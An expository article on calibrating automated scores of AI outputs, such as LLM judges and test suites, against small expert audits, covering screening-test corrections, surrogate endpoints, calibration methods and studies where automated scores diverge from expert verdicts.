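# Calibrating automated scores against a few expert audits of AI systems, and what happens to the calibration after retraining

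## What automated scores and expert audits measure

In an expert audit of an AI system, qualified people examine what the system did and give a verdict on it. For example, a physician might decide whether a medical answer is safe to follow, or a security engineer whether generated code creates a vulnerability. The verdict, Y for short, is what a developer or regulator wants to know, but it is slow and expensive to get. An expert who needs fifteen minutes per answer would spend 2,500 hours on 10,000 answers, well over a working year. So experts read a small sample, and a cheaper automated method scores the rest.

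An automated proxy is cheaper than an expert audit, and S denotes its score. The proxy is often an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's outputs. For code, it may be a test suite, which runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones. It may also be a classifier, a model that sorts outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while producing an output, instead of the output itself.

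A test suite measures whether code passes the tests that somebody thought to write. An LLM judge measures whether another language model grades an answer as right, which it may do even when the answer is wrong. Both can differ from an expert's verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines commercial agents that carry out transactions over multi-turn conversations. In one batch, the automated check reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

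Experts also make mistakes, which the statistical methods mostly ignore. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human graders agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and treats the result as the truth. The way an audit is run can also bias its labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form on which people entered their labels also showed the LLM judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls the labels toward the judge. Such an audit tends to make the judge look better than it is. In many experiments in this field, the "expert" label comes from an answer key or a stronger language model rather than an expert.

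### Three meanings of calibration

People use "calibration" for three different tasks, and they can easily do one while believing they have done another.

In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers to a model's stated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Checking this requires knowing which answers are right.

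Survey statisticians and epidemiologists correct a measured rate for the known errors of the measuring tool. If a judge passes many bad answers, for example, the share it passes has to be adjusted to estimate the share of good answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, applied this kind of correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used the error rates from this test to correct the model's output on 65,704 pairs.

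Engineers who build LLM judges often use "calibration" differently, to mean rewriting the judge's rubric or examples until its grades agree with the experts'. This changes the judge instead of correcting for its errors. It is worth doing, but some errors remain, as Fiedler (2026) notes from earlier work on prompt optimisation and fine-tuning in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a single-author preprint. Changing the rubric can also change the judge's error rates, so they need to be measured again on cases not used in the tuning.

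For audits, the relevant sense of calibration is correction, in a slightly wider form. Evaluators use the audited sample, the n cases with both a proxy score and an expert verdict, to learn a calibration function f. This function predicts the expert's verdict from the score and perhaps from features of the case, such as its length. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* involves two of the senses of calibration. It studies whether the confidence of recommender systems can be trusted when they name items that may not exist in the catalogue, and it also corrects an LLM judge's measured rates for the judge's errors. On MovieLens, a film dataset, the correction relied on three labels for items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

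### A judge that passes 80%

Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers. An LLM judge passes 80% of them, and experts audit a random sample of 200. The scored pass rate, p, is 80%. The true pass rate, θ, is unknown. It is the share that experts would pass if they audited all 10,000.

Expert verdicts can reveal two kinds of error in the judge's grades, failing a good answer and passing a bad one. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. Let the judge's sensitivity be 0.90 and its specificity 0.70, the values Lee and colleagues use for illustration.

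| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Of every 100 answers experts would pass | 90 (sensitivity 0.90) | 10 |
| Of every 100 answers experts would fail | 30 | 70 (specificity 0.70) |

Each row of the table starts from 100 answers, so the table describes the judge and doesn't show how many of the system's answers are good. In practice, both figures would be estimates from the 200 audited cases, and the specificity would be based only on the cases that the experts marked as failures, of which a decent system would have few.

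"Positive" means a good answer here, but it means a disease in medicine and a defect in much of the work on monitoring. For example, the LLM judge in *Catching One in Five* had a sensitivity to defects of about 0.2, counting patterns of defects rather than individual defects, which is a specificity of about 0.2 in the table's terms.

Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, J = q1 + q0 − 1. For the judge above, J is 0.60, the difference between the 90% of good answers it passes and the 30% of bad answers it passes. A perfect proxy has a J of 1. A proxy that passes every answer has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so its J is 0 and its scored pass rate is 100% for every system.

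The judge in the example is much better than that, but its pass rates still cover only part of the scale. It would pass 30% of the answers if all of them were bad and 90% if all of them were good. Every system's pass rate therefore falls between 30% and 90%, and a pass rate of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of the answers are good. A little algebra with q1 and q0 corrects the distortion.

Scoring more answers automatically makes the estimate of p more precise, but the quantity we want is θ. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that should catch the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the 80%, ordinary sampling theory gives an interval for p from about 79.2% to 80.8%, which is narrow because 10,000 answers is a large sample. The expert verdicts on the 200 audited answers, taken alone, would give an interval for θ of five or six points on either side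 of their average. Calibration aims to estimate θ better than either the automated scores or the expert verdicts can alone.

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value, and for raw judge scores it can be very low. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had several systems answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and put 95% intervals around the uncorrected scores of an LLM judge. In 50 repetitions, the interval never contained the true value. Intervals that used a small set of expensive labels to correct the scores, and that allowed for the uncertainty of the correction, reached about 95% coverage. The true values in this preprint came from GPT-5, a stronger model than the judge, rather than from human experts. GPT-5's labels still cost 16 times as much as the judge's.

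### From screening tests to surrogate endpoints

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they often have only a quick test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a way to correct it.

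*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method and applies it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey. On a rapid HIV test, 12 of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the same kind of test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. At that false positive rate, about seven of the 225 participants would test positive even if none were infected. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mostly because the false positive rate was measured on only 32 people.

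Clinical trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for an outcome, such as death, that would take years to observe. Surrogates are less direct than screening tests, which try to detect the disease itself. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed the strict criterion that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, so that once the surrogate's history is known, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of that outcome.

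*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) argues that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a valid substitute for it. Its best-known example concerns ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year came to take them. A later trial in patients who had survived a heart attack ultimately recorded 63 deaths among those treated with two of the drugs, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about why the drugs killed people, but they think the most likely explanation is that a treatment also affects survival in ways that the surrogate does not capture.

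Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes how a treatment can improve a surrogate that is strongly and positively correlated with the outcome, yet make the outcome worse.

The same thing can easily happen with an LLM judge. In an invented example, experts pass 80% of a system's answers, and a judge with the error rates in the table passes 78%. The developer then changes the system to write longer and more confident answers. Experts pass only 75% of these, but the bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and it passes 82.5%. The judge's grades correlate with quality both before and after the change, yet anyone who looked only at the score would have shipped the worse version. Landesberg and Narayan describe verbose and sycophantic answers as the everyday form of this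 problem, because judges score them highly even though users do not benefit.

Surrogates can still be useful. Economists have the same difficulty with policies whose effects take a decade to show, and *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The paper tested this method on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme. It withheld the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn the relation between early and late outcomes. With six quarters of early data, the method produced estimates close to the nine-year effect on employment. Using several measures makes the prediction less vulnerable to flaws in any one of them. For example, an advertiser who judges advertisements by clicks alone will overrate clickbait, which raises clicks without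 raising interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website removes part of this error.

### The stationarity assumption

The Riverside estimate worked only because early employment had the same relation to the long-term outcome there as at the other three sites. Athey and colleagues (2025) call this assumption comparability in the published version. Under comparability, the outcome has the same distribution, given the surrogates and the background characteristics, in the sample used to learn the relation and in the sample where it is applied. They remark that people rarely discuss the assumption explicitly, although everyone who uses a surrogate relies on it.

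Its counterpart for AI audits is the stationarity assumption, that the relation between score and verdict is the same now as when the experts audited the sample. On the day of the audit, this requires little assuming because the 200 audited answers are a random draw from the 10,000. The assumption becomes important when the developer updates the system or the judge and keeps using the old calibration. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on a version of it within a single study, and lists as a limitation that the error rates from 164 pairs have to hold for all 65,704.

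"The relation" can mean two things, though, and when quality changes, one can stay fixed while the other shifts. The screening tradition assumes that error rates are fixed, so the judge always passes, say, 90% of good answers. The surrogate index assumes that the meaning of a score is fixed, so a constant share of the answers the judge passes are good. With the judge that passes 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, 75% of passed answers are good if half of a system's answers are good. If 90% of the system's answers are good, that share rises to 96%. A calibration function fitted before the improvement would then be too pessimistic, even though the judge's error rates are the same.

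This seems to favour the screening version, and Lee and colleagues argue that a correction based on error rates survives such shifts. That holds if the judge's grade depends only on whether the answer is correct, which is a strong assumption. Fiedler had one judge, Mistral Large, grade two models' answers to the same biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using the answer key in place of an expert. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, and the second value was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

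The assumption can't be checked from scores alone. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions behind the surrogate index have no testable implications in their setting, where the long-term outcome is missing from the experiment itself. An economist may have to wait nine years for the missing data, but someone auditing an AI system can usually get it within days by asking experts to read some of the new answers. Landesberg and Narayan build their method on that difference. They reserve a small number of labels for each new system or period and use them to test whether the old calibration still gives the right average.

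## How far automated scores depart from expert verdicts

Several teams have collected both automated scores and slower expert reviews of the same, or nearly the same, AI work. The two often differ widely, and the automated score is usually more favorable. The gap has four main causes: the automated score may measure something narrower than the expert does, reward style or length, be produced without knowledge that the expert has, or contain a mistake. Experts also disagree with one another, so part of a measured gap can come from errors in the expert reviews.

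### Code that passes its tests

Developers propose edits to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many coding benchmarks judge proposed edits with a test suite instead of maintainers.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI agents, tested a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. Only one of those four got the core functionality wrong, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent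 on a whole task. They warn that both projects have unusually high standards.

Four pull requests is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) fixed both problems by paying four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models had written the code for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with an automated grader. The maintainers did not know whether each request came from a model or a person. On average, the share of tasks with a change they would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a change that passed the grader.

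The maintainers' verdicts were noisy too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a merge rate of 34% counts as 50%. The average gap then shrinks to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

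That division assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI changes as often as human ones and never accept a bad change. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the real gap is wider. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, so sampling error alone puts it anywhere from about 55% to 81%. By rough arithmetic, the gap could then be between 18 and 30 points, and METR's intervals don't account for this. There is clearly a gap, but its size is much less certain than the standard error suggests.

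Most of the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts arises because tests only check how code behaves on certain inputs, while maintainers have to work with the code afterwards. They rejected changes for bad style and for ignoring the project's conventions, but also for more serious faults, such as breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. METR doesn't claim that the models can't do better, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise after a review.

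The gap also differed between models. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than the Anthropic models' code in the study, so a correction fitted to one model's code could easily be wrong for another's. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, and the trend mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were state of the art when released.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI, in an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers read 31 changes that the grader had rejected, on 27 issues, and found valid solutions on only one issue. That's reassuring, but with only 27 issues, the true share of issues with valid solutions among the rejected changes could be nearly one in five.

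### Written benchmarks and a laboratory trial

A written benchmark can accurately measure what a model knows but poorly predict what people can do with the model. By mid-2025, the leading language models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Many people took those scores as a sign that the models would help beginners do difficult laboratory work.

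Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked on tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had picked for their benchmark scores. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

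Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Subject-matter experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Too few people finished for the trial to show that the models were useless. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 that the forecasters expected. But the forecasters did badly overestimate how many beginners would succeed with a model's help. On cell culture, a single task that many more people managed, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

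Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, so a good score doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Second, the participants, who had four hours of training in using language models, may not have used them as well as they could have. The trial can't separate these explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for manual skills that people learn by watching.

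The trial used models from mid-2025, so its success rates may not hold for current ones. It also compared benchmarks with outcomes only in general terms. None of its cases has both a benchmark score and an expert verdict, so nobody could fit a calibration function to its data.

### Language models as reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

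The agents also received reviews from language models as they worked. One AI reviewer was given only the finished document and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than the authors' verdicts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the authors later made, but did not weigh them by seriousness. Knowing which faults are fatal to a paper is a large part of an expert's knowledge. The authors considered the hand-picked and synthetic data among the most damaging faults, while the AI reviews listed it alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints alike.

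The AI reviewer rejected both papers, and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have the same record. Neither paper was good, so the study can't show how often the AI reviewer would pass a good one, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The human verdicts also have weaknesses, because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the same questions.

A much larger comparison comes from a company, Sovrano AI. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks about decisions that European executives face. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers of six models, with two experts for every answer. A language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, graded the same answers using the same general rubric, scored from 1 to 5, and the same checklist of requirements for each task.

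The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but it spread their scores further apart. It gave the best model, Fable 5, an average rubric score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. The gap between the two models was therefore 1.82 points for the judge and 1.10 for the experts. A developer who replaced the weaker model with the stronger one and relied on the judge would overstate the improvement by about two-thirds.

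On the checklist of specific requirements, the judge scored all six models lower than the experts did, by 0.9 percentage points for Fable 5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large. On general quality, it scored Fable 5 higher than the experts did. A judge that rewards polish would produce this pattern, though other explanations also fit. Telling them apart would require changing an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. Test suites have the opposite weakness, since they don't measure the style that maintainers care about.

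### How well experts agree with each other

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two experts give the same verdict, but it can be badly misleading. If two people each fail 5% of the answers at random, they will agree about 90% of the time.

Statisticians compare raters' agreement with what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when the raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, as two people would if they rated answers without reading them.

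*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure for experts who graded AI answers about news and politics. The researchers, most of them at the company Forum AI, wrote detailed standards with senior journalists and policy specialists, then tuned LLM judges to apply them. At least two experts labelled each test case, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a category's cases that the judge finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct, averaged over the categories. A perfect judge would score 1.

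| What the raters decided | Test cases (approx.) | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against the settled label (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 150 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether a factual claim holds up | 300 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 160 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way a slanted answer leans | 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

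The two measures are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. The row on factual claims is surprising because experts agreed much less about these than about political neutrality. According to Wilde and colleagues, the experts mostly differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could disagree about how many states are enough to support a claim about what "most states" openly say.

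A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, either the judge was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical flaw. A good part of the judge's apparent error therefore came from the audit. But the review covered only this kind of disagreement, so it could only improve the judge's record. Raters were also supposed to mark ambiguous claims as true, so flagging one was still an error under the audit's standards.

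Errors in the expert labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose an expert and a judge are each right on 90% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of cases, so anyone who treats the expert as infallible will underestimate the judge's accuracy. But if their only mistakes are accepting the same confident wrong answers, they will agree on every case and the judge will appear to be 100% accurate.

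Peer reviewers also disagree with one another. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

A judge can agree with experts better than they agree with each other. In *EuroExec*, two experts ranking the same six answers put about 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order, while the judge and an expert agreed on about 11. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's exaggerated scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their measure of agreement uses only the order of the answers. It seems more likely that one expert's ranking contains a lot of noise and the judge's contains less, though the judge could still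 be consistently wrong. Averaging the experts removes some of that noise, and the judge did agree better with the average.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Two labels can differ without either being wrong. For example, a comment may be offensive in one culture and harmless in another, so a careful reader might accept either label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. The usual procedure hides this indeterminacy by making each rater choose one label and then merging the choices into a single "gold" label for each case. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable label.

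Suppose a share *a* of raters think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, and a share *b* think both labels are reasonable. If a fraction *c* of the second group pick "toxic" when forced to choose, the share of "toxic" labels is *a* + *c* × *b*. A result of 50% could mean that half of the raters are sure the comment is toxic and the other half are sure it isn't, or that every rater finds both labels reasonable and picks one at random. The full model also allows for mistakes caused by inattention.

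People and language models may label borderline cases differently, and this can change which judge looks best. Imagine 100 comments, of which 30 are plainly toxic, 30 are plainly harmless and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, the human raters call all 40 borderline comments harmless. Judge A does the same, but it misses six of the plainly toxic comments. Judge B gets all 60 clear cases right and calls half of the borderline ones toxic.

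| Out of 100 comments | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the single human label | 94 | 80 |
| Verdict is defensible | 94 | 100 |
| Verdict suits a site that flags anything a reasonable reader could call toxic | 54 | 80 |

By the usual standard, Judge A is clearly better, although it is the only one that made indefensible mistakes. Despite those mistakes, it would be a better choice than Judge B for a site that wants to remove only plainly toxic comments. Someone has to decide what the verdict is for, and requiring a single label hides that decision.

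Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with five commercial language models that judged toxicity on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. Toxicity is an especially contested label, so the effect may be smaller where experts share firm professional standards.

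Audit planners can avoid this problem by letting experts mark every verdict they would accept, or by offering a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to choose it. If an audit has already collected single labels, evaluators have to make an assumption about how undecided raters chose. Statistical corrections don't remove the problem, because they pull a judge's scores towards the labels the audit recorded.

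### What a high agreement figure licenses

High agreement justifies using the judge in place of another expert on cases like the audited ones, provided that the experts didn't see its verdicts and we know how much they agree with each other. The fact-checkers agreed so little among themselves that an F1 score of 0.69 is better than it looks. High agreement can also justify using the judge to rank systems that differ as much as those in the comparison. *EuroExec* supports that use, but the same data show that a judge can get the ranking right and the size of the differences wrong.

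A high agreement rate doesn't show that the judge catches failures. If experts would pass 95% of a system's answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, agrees only 89% of the time, but it is the only one of the two that catches any bad answers. For an audit, sensitivity and specificity matter more than overall agreement.

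An error rate measured on one sample may not hold outside it. The precision and recall that Wilde and colleagues report for factual claims imply that their judge wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the true claims in the test set as false. At that rate, it would have called about a quarter of all claims in the whole benchmark false, but it called only 0.85% to 4.3% of them false, depending on which model wrote the answers. Correcting the benchmark's results with the test set's error rates would therefore give a negative share of false claims. The researchers had raised the share of false claims in the test set to 20% so they could measure both kinds of error, and this probably brought in harder claims as well.

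## Predicting the expert's verdict on a single case

A judge's sensitivity and specificity, combined with the share of answers experts would pass, give the probability that an expert would pass a particular answer. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, grades a system whose answers experts would pass 80% of the time. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 72 that experts would pass and 6 that they would fail, so an answer it passes has a 92% chance of being one experts would pass. It fails 8 that experts would pass and 14 that they would fail, so for an answer it fails, the chance is 36%. Because the judge gives only two grades, these two percentages fully define its calibration function f.

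Many judges give a finer score, say from 0 to 100. Evaluators have to learn from the audited sample how likely an expert is to pass an answer with a given score, because an answer that scores 70 won't necessarily have a 70% chance of passing. The methods for learning this differ mainly in the shape they allow f to take.

### Isotonic regression, step by step

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Suppose experts have audited ten answers, with the invented results below.

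| Judge's score | Expert's verdict (1 = pass) | Isotonic prediction | Logistic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 38 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 52 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 66 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 74 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 83 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 91 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The method sorts the cases by score, then looks for neighbours whose verdicts are in the wrong order. The answer that scored 38 passed and the one that scored 45 failed, so the method pools them and gives both their average, 1/2. The answer that scored 52 also failed. Its verdict counts as 0, which is lower than 1/2, so the method adds it to the pool and the average drops to 1/3.

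The same thing happens at higher scores. Pooling the pass at 66 with the failure at 74 gives 1/2, which is lower than the prediction of 1 at 60, so that answer is pooled with them and all three get 2/3. The predictions now never fall as the score increases, going from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3 to 1, so the method stops.

To predict the verdict on a new answer, an evaluator uses the value of the step its score falls on. A score of 70 gets 2/3. A score of 56 falls between two steps, and software either uses the lower step's value or interpolates linearly between the two.

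The ten predictions add up to five, the number of answers the experts passed. The two totals always match, because pooling only replaces verdicts with their average. So the predictions have the right average on the audited sample even when many of them are wrong.

The function is least reliable at its ends. An answer that scores 95 gets a predicted pass probability of 100% based on two audited cases, although two passes out of two are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 16%. The function is flat below the lowest audited score and above the highest. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside the audited range.

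### Logistic and temperature scaling

Logistic scaling (Platt scaling) fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead of steps. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−(A·S + B)), where S is the score and A and B are the only two numbers to learn. For the ten answers, A is about 0.061 and B is about −3.4. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so two cases can't make a prediction certain.

Temperature scaling is for proxies that already report a probability. It turns the probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and divides them by a single number T. With a T of 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%. This can correct an overconfident judge, but 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so it can't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

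The Brier score, one way to compare such methods, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the verdict, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. On the same ten answers used to fit them, isotonic regression scores 0.13 and the logistic curve 0.18. If we instead leave out each answer in turn, refit on the other nine and predict the missing verdict, isotonic regression scores 0.33 and the logistic curve about 0.28. Ignoring the judge and predicting the average of the other nine verdicts scores 0.31, which is better than isotonic regression.

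Ten invented cases can't settle which method is better, but the reversal has a general cause. A single odd verdict can move a whole step of the isotonic fit, but it bends the logistic curve only slightly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which compares calibration methods on the combined scores of several LLM judges, reports a similar problem on benchmark data. When the combined scores took few distinct values, isotonic regression memorised the calibration data, so its error appeared excellent. The paper recommends logistic scaling as the fallback when calibration data are scarce.

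The logistic curve is therefore the safer choice for an audit of a few dozen cases. With several hundred, isotonic regression becomes more attractive, because auditing more cases doesn't fix a logistic curve that has the wrong shape.

### Two-stage calibration

A function of the score alone makes the same prediction for any two answers with the same score. This is a problem if the judge rates long answers more favorably than experts do. Suppose that among answers scoring around 80, experts pass 85% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones. With equal numbers of each, the function would predict 75% for all of them. A developer who made the system's answers longer would then get predictions that were too high.

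Two-stage calibration uses length, or any other feature that an evaluator can compute for every case, alongside the score. In Landesberg and Narayan's version, a flexible curve first predicts the expert's label from the score and length. The method then ranks the cases by that prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks instead of the raw scores. In the example, a long answer with a score of 80 would rank below a short one with the same score. The isotonic step also makes the average prediction match the average label on the audited sample.

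This correction removes only the part of the judge's preference for longer answers that the experts don't share. If the experts prefer longer answers to the same degree, length doesn't help predict their verdict once the score is known, so the correction makes no adjustment for length.

Every added feature uses up some of the information in the audited sample, so it makes little sense to add ten features when there are only 100 labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the same point about adding judges. On the real benchmarks it covers, simple ways of combining judges into one score often captured most of the useful signal, though many of the differences were small.

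### Checking the predictions

Evaluators have to test a calibration function on cases it wasn't fitted to, but with few expert labels they can't set many aside. Cross-fitting lets them use every case for both fitting and testing. An evaluator with 200 audited cases splits them into five groups of 40, fits the function on four groups and predicts the verdicts in the fifth, then repeats this until every case has a prediction from a function fitted without it. Answers to the same prompt should stay in the same group, or the function may be tested on near-copies of cases it was fitted to. The evaluator can then fit the final function to all 200 cases.

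*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from an expert panel to calibrate three LLM judges. Of these scores, 300 were for diagnoses by language models and 30 were for diagnoses made on the ward. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic regression for each judge on each of four measures, such as clinical reasoning and patient safety. The judges had been stricter than the panel, and calibration raised their scores until the average difference was zero. But isotonic regression guarantees that result on the data it was fitted to, so it doesn't show that the calibrated scores predict individual verdicts well. The researchers also ran a five-fold test, which can show whether they do.

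Scores that are correct on average can still predict individual verdicts very poorly. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with ratings from people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated AI answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. They accepted 61.1% of the test-set answers, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the configuration.

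Cross-validated isotonic regression almost eliminated the error in the average rating, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and even the best calibrated judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.85. Each answer was rated by only one worker, so some of the unexplained variation is noise in the workers' ratings. The judges may therefore predict an answer's true quality better than these figures suggest, but they predict a particular worker's rating poorly.

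Lyu and Thompson also found that using a cut-off to turn predicted ratings into verdicts can introduce errors, even when the ratings are calibrated. Suppose workers rate a certain kind of answer 5 half the time and 8 the other half. The calibrated rating is 6.5, so a cut-off of 7 rejects every such answer, although workers accept half of them. Applying the cut-off to calibrated ratings left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable answers. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly cut the error to 0.1 points or less, but so did predicting the same acceptance rate for every answer without using a judge.

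Three common checks look at the probabilities themselves, and all of them are noisy with 100 to 200 labels.

A reliability diagram groups cases by predicted probability and plots the share that experts passed in each group. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. But 200 labels split into ten equal groups leave only 20 per group, and if the true pass rate in a group is 80%, the observed rate can easily be 17 or 18 points off. With 100 labels, it can be 25 points off. A point far from the diagonal may therefore be due to chance.

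Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram as one number, the average distance between predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size. Distances can't be negative, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. If every group had a true pass rate of 80% and the predictions were perfect, the ECE would still average about 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.10 with 100. An ECE of 0.08 on such a sample is therefore almost no evidence about whether the predictions are wrong. ECE also doesn't penalize uninformative predictions, so predicting the overall pass rate for every case gives a nearly perfect score.

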